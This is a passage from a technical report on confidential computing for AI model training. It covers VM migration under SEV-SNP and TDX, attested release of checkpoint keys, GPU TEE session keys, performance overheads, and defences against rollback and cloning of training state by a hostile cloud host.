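Their second concern is the migration agent. Because AMD specifies so little about it, a cloud provider might convince an outsider that a guest runs on up-to-date firmware when it does not. The earlier version of the paper calls this a vulnerability and suggests slight design changes that would let third parties detect a migration to a vulnerable platform. The revised version more cautiously describes a scenario consistent with AMD's specification, and discusses how hard it is to remove the weakness completely while keeping migration seamless. If every message had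 to identify its platform, the guest would have to detect each move, which seamless migration is meant to avoid.

The researchers did not run the attacks on hardware, because QEMU and KVM, the usual open-source virtualisation software, did not fully support SNP migration at the time. They believe the attacks are consistent with both the specification and the firmware, but they did not demonstrate a break of a cloud service.

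The analysis used the specification from September 2023. AMD published revisions in October 2024 and January 2025, but their change lists mention no new protection for the migration commands and nothing that ties guest messages to a platform. The weakness was therefore still present in January 2025, at least in the specification.

### What the software supports

SNP migration may not be available to most operators. The Linux 6.16 kernel documentation, from 2025, lists KVM commands for sending and receiving SEV guests, but for SNP guests it lists only the three commands that launch them.

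AMD's *Confidential Guest Services with Secure VM Service Module on SEV-SNP* (2022) outlines a migration method that the company's developers have been working on. It uses a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), a small program inside the guest with more privileges than the guest's operating system. The destination starts its own SVSM, and the source uses that SVSM's attestation report to negotiate a transport key. The source's SVSM then encrypts the guest's pages and marks them read-only, so that it can detect later changes and resend those pages. Finally, the guest stops on the source and starts on the destination.

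This would be closer to live migration under TDX than the swap procedure is, because the guest could keep training during most of the copying. The guest's own launch measurement would also cover the code that checks the destination, so an auditor could verify that code without a separate report from an agent.

The work was still unfinished two years later. *SNP Live Migration with guest-memfd & mirror VM*, a 2024 AMD presentation by Gupta, compares two ways to run the SVSM during a migration, either in a temporary "mirror" VM that shares the guest's memory or on extra virtual processors in the guest itself. The mirror VM had run into a Linux limit that tied a guest's private memory to a single VM. Some code existed for the extra processors. Gupta still listed the attestation handshake, the transfer of processor state and the final check of the migrated guest among the tasks for SNP.

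In March 2026, AMD revised the guest's interface to the module in *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026). A given hypervisor may still be unable to migrate guests, so a developer should ask the provider which parts it has implemented.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer SEV-SNP guests. Their support for migration may differ from KVM's, because a provider can use its own hypervisor or add private changes to KVM. Before a long run, the developer should ask the provider whether it migrates SNP guests and, if so, request the agent's code and attestation report. Without a clear answer, it is safer to assume that preemption will end the guest. B would then be a new launch, like C, and would need to get the checkpoint key some other way.

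### Compared with TDX

The table compares SNP migration through an agent, without help from the guest, with TDX migration.

| | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the destination? | The migration agent, by rules its author chooses | The Migration TD, by rules its author chooses |
| Who holds the keys that protect the moving state? | The firmware and the migration agents | The TDX modules and the Migration TDs |
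| What prevents two running copies? | A's firmware stops the guest, and the agents must import it only once | The TDX modules exchange tokens, and the Migration TDs must not reuse keys |
| Can the state wait for a destination? | Yes, if the agent supports it | No |
| What can an outsider see? | The agent's REPORT_ID, the current TCB version and, unless hidden, the chip's identifier | A hash identifying the Migration TD, the current TCB version and a platform-specific signature |

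An outsider can check a Migration TD more easily than an SNP migration agent. A TDX guest's evidence includes a hash of the Migration TD, which an auditor can compare directly with the value expected for a known program. An SNP guest's report includes REPORT_ID_MA, which is a random number, so an auditor who receives only that report can identify the agent but not the code it runs.

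## Releasing the checkpoint key to a replacement machine

When machine B fails at step 17,400, it leaves only encrypted files, so its replacement, C, can resume only if the checkpoint key K is also stored outside B. In attested key release, a key service holds K. The training software encrypts its checkpoints under K and writes them to ordinary storage. The service gives K to any new machine whose attestation evidence satisfies a policy, so C never has to communicate with B.

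Nothing in the encrypted checkpoint depends on a particular chip, so the run could move from an Intel machine to an AMD one as long as the policy lists an acceptable measurement for each. Neither company's migration protocol allows such a move.

### The exchange, message by message

Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers inside confidential VMs, includes a key service called Trustee. Its Key Broker Service talks to the guest, its Attestation Service checks the evidence, and a third component stores the expected measurements. *KBS Attestation Protocol* names the four messages between guest and broker: request, challenge, attestation and response. In simplified form, C would get its key like this:

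1. **Request.** C's software generates a temporary key pair in protected memory, tells the service what kind of TEE it runs in, and asks for K.
2. **Challenge.** The service replies with a random number that it has never used before.
3. **Attestation.** C obtains evidence containing a hash of the random number and its temporary public key. It sends the evidence and the public key to the service, along with evidence from its GPUs.
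4. **Response.** The service checks everything against its policy, encrypts K under C's temporary public key and sends it.

Several components may share the work in step 4. In Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation*, the broker passes the evidence to the attestation service, applies its own policy to the result, and then fetches the secret from a key-management service. According to Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee*, the attestation service first verifies the hardware's signature and converts the evidence into a common format, so one policy engine can handle different kinds of TEE.

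The host carries all four messages and can block them, but it cannot read K without C's temporary private key. The hash prevents the host from substituting another key or reusing old evidence, as in any attestation that carries a public key.

### What the policy has to check

Confidential Containers' *Policies* distinguishes an attestation policy, which sets out how to judge the evidence, from a resource policy, which determines which workloads receive which secrets. A training run needs both, because evidence can be valid and still come from the wrong run.

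| Field | Where C's value comes from | Rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | CPU evidence | On the list of approved programs | The host starts a program that publishes K |
| TCB version | CPU evidence | At or above a minimum | K goes to a machine with a known vulnerability |
| Debugging | CPU evidence | Off | The host reads K from memory |
| GPU mode and firmware | GPU evidence | Confidential mode, approved firmware | The software copies the model to an unprotected GPU |
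| Run identity | Launch configuration recorded in the evidence | Matches the run that uses K | Another job with the same software gets K |
| Segment number | C's request, hashed into the evidence | One more than the last number the service recorded | Two machines can both start segment 3 |

The hardware has no record of training runs, so the designer has to supply the last two fields. On SEV-SNP, the run identity could go in the field that the hypervisor fills in at launch, which the attestation report includes. Because the host chooses that value, the training software has to read it and refuse configuration files and checkpoints from any other run. Otherwise a host could label an unrelated job with the right identity and obtain K for it.

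Checking the segment number depends even more on the service. C can claim to be starting segment 3, and the evidence shows that measured software made the claim, but only the service's records show whether another machine has already started that segment. Comparing the claim with those records is not enough to ensure that there is a single successor.

Every planned code change needs a policy change, because the new program has a new measurement. In Trustee, an administrator sets both policies through a client program or a configuration file. Anyone with that access can approve a program that reveals K, and so effectively holds K. An auditor who relies on the policy therefore needs a veto over policy changes, or at least a log of them that the developer cannot edit.

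### Why it works after B fails

The service must have K before B writes anything that the run will later need. In the example:

1. The training software generates K on A, and A deposits it with the service before saving its first checkpoint.
2. B proves what it is running, receives K, and loads the checkpoint from step 10,000.
3. B saves checkpoints up to step 17,000, all encrypted under K, and then fails.
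4. C goes through the same exchange as B did and loads the checkpoint from step 17,000.

B does nothing in step 4, so the step can proceed even if B has lost power, has a burned-out processor or is unreachable over the network.

If the software uses a new key for each segment, B has to wait for the service to confirm that it has stored the new key permanently before writing a checkpoint under it. If B failed between writing the checkpoint and depositing the key, nobody could open the file. B should also keep the previous checkpoint until it receives that confirmation. With key wrapping, the service can hold one long-lived key that encrypts the others, which keeps these deposits small.

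Attested key release makes every restart depend on the service. If the service is down, a run on sixty servers stops at its next restart, even if all the servers and checkpoints are fine. Under Alder's migration protocol, by contrast, two machines in the same data centre can complete a handover between themselves.

### Who should hold K?

The simplest way to release K is through the cloud provider's key-management service, usually backed by a hardware security module. Microsoft calls this feature secure key release in Azure. An attestation service checks the VM's evidence and issues a signed token, and the key store checks the token against the key's release policy before releasing K. The developer has no servers to run, and the provider already stores keys in several places. However, the developer adopted TEEs to avoid trusting the provider, which now runs the software that decides which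 machines get K. A hardware module protects K from theft, but if it accepts tokens from the provider's attestation service, a dishonest provider could issue a false one.

A broker like Trustee lets the developer choose another operator. It can store secrets itself or fetch them from an external key-management service or hardware module. Using Trustee does not automatically put K inside a TEE. NVIDIA's quickstart for confidential GPU containers runs it in ordinary Docker containers on the local machine, where an administrator could read the broker's memory. (The quickstart's test succeeds even if the broker refuses the request, because a refusal shows that the client reached the policy engine.) To keep K from the broker's operator, the developer has to run the broker in a TEE and have the training software check the broker's evidence before depositing K.

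Edgeless Systems designed MarbleRun to work this way. The MarbleRun Coordinator runs in an SGX enclave and enforces a manifest, a file that lists the programs in a deployment and the secrets each may receive. An outsider can attest the Coordinator and check which manifest it enforces.

The developer can also avoid having a single holder. In Shamir's secret sharing, the software treats K as a number and picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is K:

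f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

All the arithmetic takes place in a finite field. Party i receives the share f(i). Any t shares determine the polynomial and therefore K, while t − 1 shares reveal nothing about K. If t is 2, the polynomial is a line. Two points determine that line, but a single point lies on one line for every possible K.

Suppose the developer, the cloud provider and an auditor each hold one share of K, and any two shares are enough to recover it. A's TEE generates K and the shares, so none of the three ever has K. When C starts, each party checks C's evidence separately and encrypts its share for C. C then combines two shares in protected memory. One party can be offline without stopping the run, and one dishonest party cannot release K alone. But the developer and the provider could together give K to a program that the auditor never approved. Requiring all three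 shares prevents this, but lets any one party stop the run by failing to respond.

| Who holds K | Who could release it improperly | What would block a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud key-management service | The provider, or anyone who can edit the policy | An outage, or the provider's refusal |
| Broker in a TEE | Anyone who can break the TEE or edit the policy | Losing every copy of the broker without a way to recover it |
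| Threshold of t out of n parties | Any t parties acting together | More than n − t parties being unavailable |

If the developer only needs to keep the model from other cloud customers, the provider's own service is probably good enough. The threshold arrangement makes more sense when the developer has to convince an auditor, because the auditor can then take part in each key release instead of relying on someone else's log.

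### When the key service itself restarts

A broker in a TEE also loses its memory when its machine fails. Its stored database has to be encrypted, and something has to protect the database's key, here called R. A second TEE-hosted service could hold R, but it would have the same problem.

Replicas help with ordinary failures. If three brokers run on different machines, a replacement can prove its identity to any broker still running and receive R. If a power cut stops all three, no broker is left to provide R. If the brokers are in the same building as the training cluster, one power cut may stop both the brokers and the run.

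After a total restart, R has to come from outside the memory of any TEE. It can come from a chip's sealing key if that particular machine still works, from a hardware security module, or from people. A cautious design prepares for this when the service first starts:

1. The broker generates R and encrypts its database under it.
2. It seals one copy of R to its own chip, for routine reboots.
3. It encrypts another copy, or shares of R, under the public keys of designated recovery holders, who keep their private keys offline.
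4. If a later instance cannot unseal R, it stops serving requests and waits. The recovery holders check its attestation evidence, decrypt their parts and send them to it over an encrypted channel.

MarbleRun follows roughly this pattern. Its manifest can name recovery keys, and a Coordinator that cannot unseal its state waits for the holders of those keys to provide what it needs.

The evidence check in step 4 is easy to skip in an emergency, when a cluster is idle and someone is asking for the key over the phone. But only this check stops the host from using a modified broker to collect R from the recovery holders. The holders should keep the expected measurement on paper, or at least somewhere that does not depend on the service they are restoring.

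Recovering R makes the database readable but does not show that the database is the latest version, so the broker can lose its record of a release, just as CTR's key service can.

### GPU session keys do not need to move

A GPU in confidential mode adds another set of keys, but the replacement machine creates its own. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the driver inside the confidential VM and the firmware on the GPU agree on a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The driver and GPU encrypt what they send each other and pass it through bounce buffers, which are areas of shared memory that the host can read but not decrypt. The keys are lost when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets.

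A checkpoint is therefore encrypted twice on its way to storage. The session key protects it between the GPU and the VM. The training software in the VM then encrypts it under K and writes it to storage. C needs K to read the checkpoint, but it doesn't need the old session key because it can set up new ones with its own GPUs.

The session can end while the VM is still running. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025), the driver normally shuts down when no program is using the GPU, which destroys the keys. The GPU then cannot start another session until it is reset, which erases its memory. NVIDIA recommends persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded even when a training process crashes on an otherwise healthy machine.

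Long runs may also have to restart just to get new session keys, because transfers fail once the supply of unused AES-GCM initialisation values runs out. The August 2025 release notes for NVIDIA's R580 software (NVIDIA, 2025) list no key rotation for Blackwell GPUs or for Protected PCIe, the mode that puts eight Hopper GPUs in one VM. In Protected PCIe mode, the operator has to shut down the VM and relaunch it to get new keys. NVIDIA does not estimate how soon a training job would reach the limit. An operator who has to relaunch can do so right after a checkpoint, so that the job loses only the time it takes to restart.

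### The release policy must cover the GPUs

If the service checks only the CPU evidence, C might receive K and then load the model onto a GPU whose protections are off. To prevent this, the service could verify the GPU evidence directly, or the measured software in the VM could check the GPU. In the second case, the service can tell from the VM's measurement that the software includes this check. Intel (2026) described a combined procedure in its Trust Authority service that attests a confidential VM and its NVIDIA H100 or B200 GPUs together.

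A GPU can accept work without having passed attestation, so seeing that it accepts work isn't enough. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that CUDA programs, which run on NVIDIA's GPUs, can start only after successful attestation. But this is controlled by a "ready" setting that software in the VM can switch on by hand, according to NVIDIA's release notes, and in the developer-tools mode the GPU starts with the setting already on. That mode exposes performance counters, which could leak information about the computation. The GPU's attestation evidence identifies the mode, so a verifier that reads the evidence will reject a GPU in developer-tools mode.

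Larger clusters have more attestation evidence to check. In Protected PCIe mode, attestation also covers the four switches that connect a server's eight GPUs, according to NVIDIA's general availability announcement. To restart a job on sixty such servers, the key service or the guests would have to check 480 GPUs, 240 switches and sixty VMs. A single GPU with outdated firmware can delay the job, so it makes sense to attest the spare servers before they are needed.

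Spares also have to be whole servers. When a host runs Confidential Containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU on it to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same VM, so an operator can't set aside two GPUs on a server that other customers are using.

### Protected GPU memory cannot be saved from outside

On ordinary GPUs, NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint tool can save a program's GPU state without the program's help. In an undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a user tried this in confidential mode and got the error "operation not supported". The person who replied treated the question as a feature request. They also confirmed that live migration did not work, explaining that a malicious operator could migrate the customer's data to a machine the operator owned. NVIDIA was looking into the feature, so a newer driver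 may behave differently.

NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* excludes live migration with GPU passthrough, which assigns a physical GPU directly to a VM. Confidential GPUs use passthrough, so neither the TDX nor the SEV-SNP procedure in the previous two sections can move a training VM while its GPUs are attached. The software could first copy all the GPU state into the VM's memory and let the host detach the GPUs, but by then it would have done most of the work of saving a checkpoint.

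Cloud support for migration is limited even without GPUs. Google Cloud's *Release notes* announced general availability of live migration for confidential VMs in April 2026, but only on C3D machines with the original AMD SEV. In June, Google added a preview of a confidential G4 machine type with one RTX PRO 6000 GPU, but the April announcement does not cover G4 machines.

For confidential GPU training, the application has to save its own checkpoints, and attested key release is the practical way to reopen them on another machine. This approach is older than confidential GPUs. Yuhala, Felber and colleagues' *Plinius* (2021) trained models inside SGX enclaves and kept an encrypted mirror of the model in persistent memory, which keeps its contents without power. It saved models 3.2 times as fast as checkpointing to disk and restored them 3.7 times as fast. Intel has since discontinued its Optane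 persistent memory, and a mirror inside one machine would not help C if that machine were gone. Plinius did show that training in an enclave can keep its progress across a restart.

### How much slower is confidential training?

Published measurements range from 11% slower to more than forty times slower, mainly because the researchers tested very different systems.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied training in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model, processes different data, and then combines its gradients with those of the other GPUs. NVIDIA had not released drivers that supported this in confidential mode, so the researchers emulated it by adding their own encryption code. With four GPUs, each training iteration took on average 8.68 times as long as it did without confidential mode across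 six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, the largest.

The overhead comes from the number of separate messages. With n GPUs and k rounds of combining gradients per iteration, the paper counts 4 × k × (n − 1) cryptographic operations. GPT-2-XL needs 142 rounds, which makes 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger batches reduced the slowdown to 3.03 times. The paper also reports that batching made the confidential run 7.31 times faster, which would leave a slowdown of about 5.7 times, so at least one of these comparisons probably uses a different baseline. Splitting the model between two GPUs, which is closer to how companies train large models, added only 21% overhead.

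Lee and colleagues checked their encryption code against a real H100 and came within 16% for image models and about 1.3% on average for language models. But they used a single GPU, so they could not test the traffic between GPUs that causes most of the slowdown.

The performance overhead is much lower on real hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from the company Confidential.ai, compared the same server, which had eight B200 GPUs and ran Intel TDX, with confidential mode on and off.

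| Training job | Time per step, off | Time per step, on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter dense model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. The paper attributes the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Common operations for combining data across GPUs lost about 10% of their bandwidth. For a training job on one current server, these figures are a better guide than the emulation.

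## Making sure the latest checkpoint is resumed, and only once

A valid key release establishes that machine C runs approved software on acceptable hardware. It does not establish which checkpoint C will load, or whether another machine is already training from the same one. A proper restart needs three separate properties:

- The state is authentic, meaning that the run's own software saved it and nobody has changed it.
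- The state is the latest, meaning that the run has saved nothing newer.
- The state has one live successor, meaning that no other machine is continuing from it.

Authenticated encryption under K lets a machine verify that a checkpoint is authentic, but not that it is the latest or that no other machine has resumed from it. After a valid key release, the host can still give C the old checkpoint from step 12,000, or start both C and D from the latest one.

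Designers often prevent rollback but forget about copies. Briongos, Karame and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) and found 14 in which a host could gain something by running several copies of the same enclave. Three of those 14 already used a monotonic counter that stopped rollback. A counter check at startup doesn't detect copies, because every copy that loads file number 17 while the counter reads 17 passes.

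None of the seven machine-learning systems in the study was vulnerable to cloning. But Briongos and colleagues counted an attack only if it exploited the enclave's state in a meaningful way, and a second copy of an ordinary training job mostly wastes electricity. Cloning is more serious for a run that signs records for an auditor, because the second copy can sign a different history. The study also lists SGX-KMS, a key management service, as vulnerable to both rollback and cloning, so a design that relies on a key service to count copies could be vulnerable too.

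The same researchers built CloneBuster, which lets an enclave look for copies of itself without outside help. Each copy fills chosen parts of the processor's cache with its own data and times how long it takes to read that data back. If another copy is running, the two keep evicting each other's data and the reads slow down. CloneBuster scored up to 0.99 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and it adds about 800 lines of trusted code. It works only within one machine, which is enough for an enclave whose sealed data cannot leave the chip. But if a key service releases K to other machines, copies can run on those machines, where CloneBuster cannot detect them.

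### Counters inside one machine

The simplest protection against rollback is a local monotonic counter, as in Alder's protocol. In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) measured 80 to 250 milliseconds to increment an SGX counter and 60 to 140 milliseconds to read one. The flash memory behind the counters wore out after about 1.05 million writes. An enclave that saved its state every 250 milliseconds would reach that limit in a few days, but a training run that saves every 2.2 hours would take more than 250 years.

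Deletion is the bigger problem, because reinstalling Intel's Platform Software or removing the BIOS battery erases all the counters. If the training software took a missing counter to mean that the run was new, the host could erase the counters and supply any earlier checkpoint. The software therefore has to stop when a counter is missing, which leaves the run stuck until somebody intervenes.

New machines are unlikely to have these counters. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes SGX's counters as deprecated, and Briongos and colleagues say they are unavailable in the cloud. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) reports that TDX and SEV have no trusted counters either, so a confidential VM needs a TPM, a hardware security module or an outside counter service. Niu, Peng and Zhang (2022) cite figures showing that a TPM takes about 97 milliseconds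 per update and lasts for 0.3 to 1.4 million writes.

Each local counter belongs to one machine. Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017) consider this the main disadvantage of local counters in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*. Vasileaidis and colleagues explain that in TALOS, the destination process terminates if a migrated counter value does not load correctly. However, a machine that has crashed cannot send its counter value.

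### ROTE: counters on several machines

ROTE, the system that Matetic and colleagues built, stores each counter on several machines. Every machine runs a Rollback Enclave that keeps counters for its own applications and for the other machines in the group. An update takes two rounds of messages:

1. The application's enclave asks the Rollback Enclave on its machine to advance the counter.
2. The Rollback Enclave increments the value, signs it and sends it to the other machines.
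3. Each of them stores the value and replies with an echo.
4. The Rollback Enclave returns the echoes. Each machine checks its own echo and sends a final acknowledgement.
5. Once enough acknowledgements have arrived, the Rollback Enclave accepts the new state and seals it.

After a restart, a Rollback Enclave collects the values that the others hold for it and compares the highest with its own sealed copy.

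The group needs n = f + 2u + 1 machines, where f is the number that an attacker may have compromised and u is the number that may be unreachable. If f and u are both 1, the group has four machines, and each update or read waits for three of them. Any two sets of three share at least two machines, and at most one of those is compromised, so every later read includes an honest machine that stored the latest update.

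An update takes 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network and hundreds of milliseconds when the group is spread over distant sites. Even the longer delay is negligible compared with the hours between checkpoints. If more than u machines are unreachable, updates stop, and the training software has to either pause or continue without protected checkpoints.

Matetic and colleagues show that an attacker can break ROTE's protection only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. That is harder if several organisations own the machines, but the host in a rented data centre may own all of them. An auditor should therefore want some of the machines to be on premises the host doesn't control.

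Other researchers have preferred simpler hardware. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes ROTE's protection as less robust than a platform counter's. *CRISP* (2024) says that ROTE is fast but that its complexity discourages adoption. It uses a counter in the replay-protected memory of a small USB computer. Such a device could still be used after machine B is gone, but somebody would have to connect it to machine C.

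### LCM: clients that remember

Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), by Brandenburger and colleagues, detects rollbacks using records kept by a service's clients, so it needs no counter or additional TEEs. Every completed operation has a sequence number, and each client stores a small, constant amount of data about the history so far. If the host restarts the service from an old state, that state conflicts with at least one client's record.

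A host can still run two copies and send some clients to each. LCM guarantees fork-linearizability, which means that once the host has separated two clients, it can never let them see each other's operations again without one of them detecting the fork. The clients can also expose the fork by comparing their histories over any channel the host does not control. LCM also reports when a majority of clients have seen an operation. All such operations belong to a single history, because any two majorities share a client.

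In tests, a key-value store running in SGX with LCM reached 72% to 98% of its throughput without LCM. LCM also keeps working when the service moves to another machine, because the clients hold the memory.

A training run has few clients in this sense. The developer, the auditor and a data owner could each keep the number and hash of the latest checkpoint, and C could request these values from them before it resumes. However, LCM assumes that all clients are honest and trust each other. In a dispute with the developer, the auditor can rely only on its own record.

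### A ledger of checkpoints

An append-only ledger records the contents of each checkpoint as well as its number. For checkpoint 17, it works like this:

1. B writes the encrypted file and computes its hash.
2. B asks the ledger service to add entry 17, with the step number, the file's hash and the hash of entry 16.
3. The service adds the entry only if 16 is still the latest, and returns a signed receipt.
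4. After B's failure, C sends the service a random challenge and asks for the latest entry. The signed reply includes the challenge, so the host cannot replay an old one.
5. C loads the file only if its hash matches.

Nimble, a ledger service from Microsoft researchers, keeps the hash of the latest entry in a group of small trusted programs running in TEEs and the history in ordinary storage. Clients have to trust a majority of these programs. If a majority lose their memory at the same time, no one can verify which entry is the latest, and the ledger stops rather than accept an older one.

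In *Rollbaccine*, Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) criticise Nimble because developers have to change their applications to call it. They also found it 208 times slower than their own system for write-heavy work. Neither objection matters much for checkpoints, because the training software would call the ledger in one place, about once every two hours.

The ledger can also be part of the key service. PALÆMON, the system in *Trust Management as a Service*, manages trust for enclaves and stores the latest root tag for each application's files, a short value that changes whenever any file does. The application sends a new tag whenever it synchronises or closes a file, or exits. PALÆMON protects its own records with an SGX counter, which could be incremented only 13 times a second, but the applications don't need their own counters. A key service could similarly give C the hash of the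 latest checkpoint whenever it releases K.

The service's own database then needs protection from rollback. *Rollbaccine* describes how to protect an ordinary database in a confidential VM without changing it. The software sits below the file system and copies disk writes to backup machines. Programs already mark the few writes that must survive a crash, so Rollbaccine waits for the backups to receive those writes and copies the rest in the background. After an attack, it restores the missing data. Chu and colleagues call this rollback resistance to distinguish it from detection, which would only reveal that the service had lost its records.

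The overhead was 19% or less in most benchmarks, but a mail-server benchmark that constantly forces data to disk had a 71% throughput overhead and 2.7 times the latency. That would be tolerable for a key service that handles a few requests an hour. Copying every 14-terabyte checkpoint to backup machines would add much more overhead, and a ledger entry already protects the checkpoint's integrity.

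*Confidential Consortium Framework* takes a stricter approach to its own ledger. A crashed node cannot simply resume from its disk, because nobody can be sure the disk is up to date. The surviving nodes keep the latest state. If all the nodes are lost at once, the latest entries are still at risk, because the copy in storage could be a valid but shortened version of the ledger.

### Leases and segment numbers

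C can find the latest checkpoint in a ledger, but D can read the same entry. To allow only one successor, the service also has to record which machine holds the current segment. C sends a request to change the record from "segment 2, machine B" to "segment 3, machine C", and the service accepts it only if the record still shows segment 2. If D sends its own request a moment later, it fails because the record already shows segment 3. The service has to check and change the record in a single operation, or C and D could both pass the check before either changed the record.

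B may still be running, though, if the host merely disconnected it. A lease, which is a permission that expires, can make B stop:

1. The service allows B to train as segment 2 for ten minutes, and B renews the lease every few minutes.
2. When the renewals stop, the service waits until the last lease has expired, with a margin for differences between clocks.
3. The service then gives segment 3 to C.
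4. If B is still alive, it sees that its lease has expired, and it stops training and signing.

The main drawback is the waiting time. A ten-minute wait on a 480-GPU cluster wastes 80 GPU-hours. A shorter lease reduces the wait, but a brief outage of the key service can then stop a healthy run. Without leases, the run depends on the key service only when it restarts.

Leases also need a clock that the host cannot slow down, but even a perfect clock would not always stop B from signing after its lease expires. Burke and colleagues assume a host that can delay a TEE for as long as it likes. Such a host could pause B just after B checks its lease, let the lease expire, start C, and then let B sign one more record. According to *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023), the threat model of T-Lease, an earlier lease design for TEEs, covers only enclaves.

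Segment numbers limit what a delayed machine can do. B labels every checkpoint and record with segment 2, and once segment 3 has begun, the service refuses anything with a lower number. Engineers call this fencing. B can still sign a record and give it to somebody directly, so fencing protects only people who check with the service before accepting it.

| Defence | What it relies on | Measured cost | When it fails |
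|---|---|---|---|
| Local counter | Counter hardware in one machine | 80–250 ms per update for SGX, about 97 ms for a TPM | The machine is lost or its counters are erased |
| ROTE | At most f compromised and u unreachable machines | 1–2 ms per update on a local network | Somebody resets the whole group |
| LCM | Honest clients that remember | 2–28% lower throughput | The host keeps the clients apart and they never compare |
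| Nimble | A majority of its trusted programs | 208 times slower than Rollbaccine for write-heavy work | A majority lose their memory |
| Rollbaccine | Backup machines in TEEs | Up to 19% in most benchmarks | The backups are lost too |
| Lease | A trustworthy clock | No general figure; recovery waits for the lease to expire | The host pauses the machine between the check and the signature |

For the example training run, a ledger with conditional updates and segment numbers is the most useful combination. Leases are worth adding if B's continued training would itself do harm.

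### A crash between saving and counting

Saving a checkpoint and advancing a counter are two operations, and B can crash between them. Suppose B is saving checkpoint 17 and the counter is still at 16.

If B increments the counter first and crashes before it finishes the file, the counter reads 17 but the newest complete file is number 16, so the software rejects that file. Brandenburger and colleagues point out that the software may then wrongly report a rollback attack by an honest server, because a crash and an attack look the same. Somebody has to override the check, but a host that had hidden file 17 would ask for the same override.

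If B saves first and crashes before it increments the counter, storage contains file 17 but the counter reads 16. The software can continue from file 16, losing 1,000 steps. When it reaches step 17,000 again, it saves another checkpoint 17 and advances the counter. Two authentic files now match the counter, and the host can choose between them. A hostile host could cause several such crashes to collect more versions.

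Saving first is the better order if the record contains the file's hash as well as its number:

1. B writes checkpoint 17 under a new file name and waits until the storage confirms that it is complete.
2. B asks the ledger to replace entry 16 with entry 17, including the hash.
3. B deletes older checkpoints only after it has received the signed confirmation.

If a crash happens before step 2, entry 16 is still the latest, and C ignores the unregistered file. If it happens after step 2, C finds entry 17 and a complete file. If B never receives the ledger's reply, it can ask the ledger for the latest entry. Untrusted storage can still falsely confirm a write and lose the file, so B should keep at least one older checkpoint for an authorised rollback.

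Brandenburger and colleagues mention earlier schemes that handle such crashes with a two-phase commit, which works only if the program can repeat its operations and get the same results. Training is often not exactly repeatable, and the host can exploit this by crashing B just before each registration and letting the run repeat the last 1,000 steps until it gets a result it likes. The ledger cannot prevent this, but every attempt needs a new segment number, so a series of segments that all start at step 16,000 would be visible. Exactly reproducible training removes the incentive, because every attempt ends with the same weights.

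### Going back on purpose

During training, the loss, which measures the model's error, sometimes jumps and stays high even with more training. Engineers then roll back to a checkpoint from before the jump, and may skip some data or lower the learning rate. If the system forbids every rollback, they have to work around the ban, perhaps by resetting the counter or registering the rest of the training as a new run. An auditor would then have less information than if the system had allowed the rollback and recorded it.

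Burke and colleagues built Rebound to permit such rollbacks while blocking secret ones. A reference monitor, a trusted service isolated from the application, handles every state change. It checks each rollback against a policy, records it in a tamper-evident log and includes it in the next sealed state. The example below applies this to a training run whose loss jumps just after step 17,000.

| Entry | Event | Current checkpoint |
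|---|---|---|
| 16 | Save | Step 16,000 |
| 17 | Save | Step 17,000 |
| 18 | Rollback, with the reason and who approved it | Step 15,000 |
| 19 | Save | Step 16,000, second version |

The entry number rises even though the step number falls. If the host later supplies the first version of step 16,000, C rejects it because its hash differs from the one in entry 19.

A rollback tool built on an ordinary counter also needs the latest sealed state to authenticate the whole list of old checkpoints from which the administrator chooses, and any checkpoints the developer has excluded. Burke and colleagues describe an attack on this list. If the latest sealed state does not cover it, the host can supply an outdated list whose seal is still valid and lead the administrator to the wrong checkpoint. The same attack can bring back an excluded checkpoint, for example one affected by corrupted data.

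The monitor has to write the log because the training software is itself under audit. A developer who controls that software could make it omit a rollback or give a false reason for one. The monitor records what changed and who requested it, but it cannot verify the stated reason.

Burke and colleagues tested Rebound with software releases in GitLab, where administrators often return to an earlier version after a faulty update. Rebound added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to complex ones, and a query took less than 13 milliseconds after 100 releases. A 14-terabyte checkpoint would take longer to hash than a software release, but the training software can compute the hash while it writes the file.

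### When two copies repeat a nonce

A fork can also reveal the keys. Many cryptographic schemes need a nonce, a number that they must never use twice with the same key. If the host restores one memory image on two machines, both copies of the random-number generator have the same state and produce the same "random" nonce.

ECDSA, a common signature scheme, is especially fragile. Let d be the private key, h the hash of the message, k the nonce, and n the number of points in the group that the scheme uses. The signature consists of r, which depends only on k, and

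s = (h + r·d) / k mod n

If C and D sign different records with the same k, they have the same r. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key:

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂) mod n

d = (s₁·k − h₁) / r mod n

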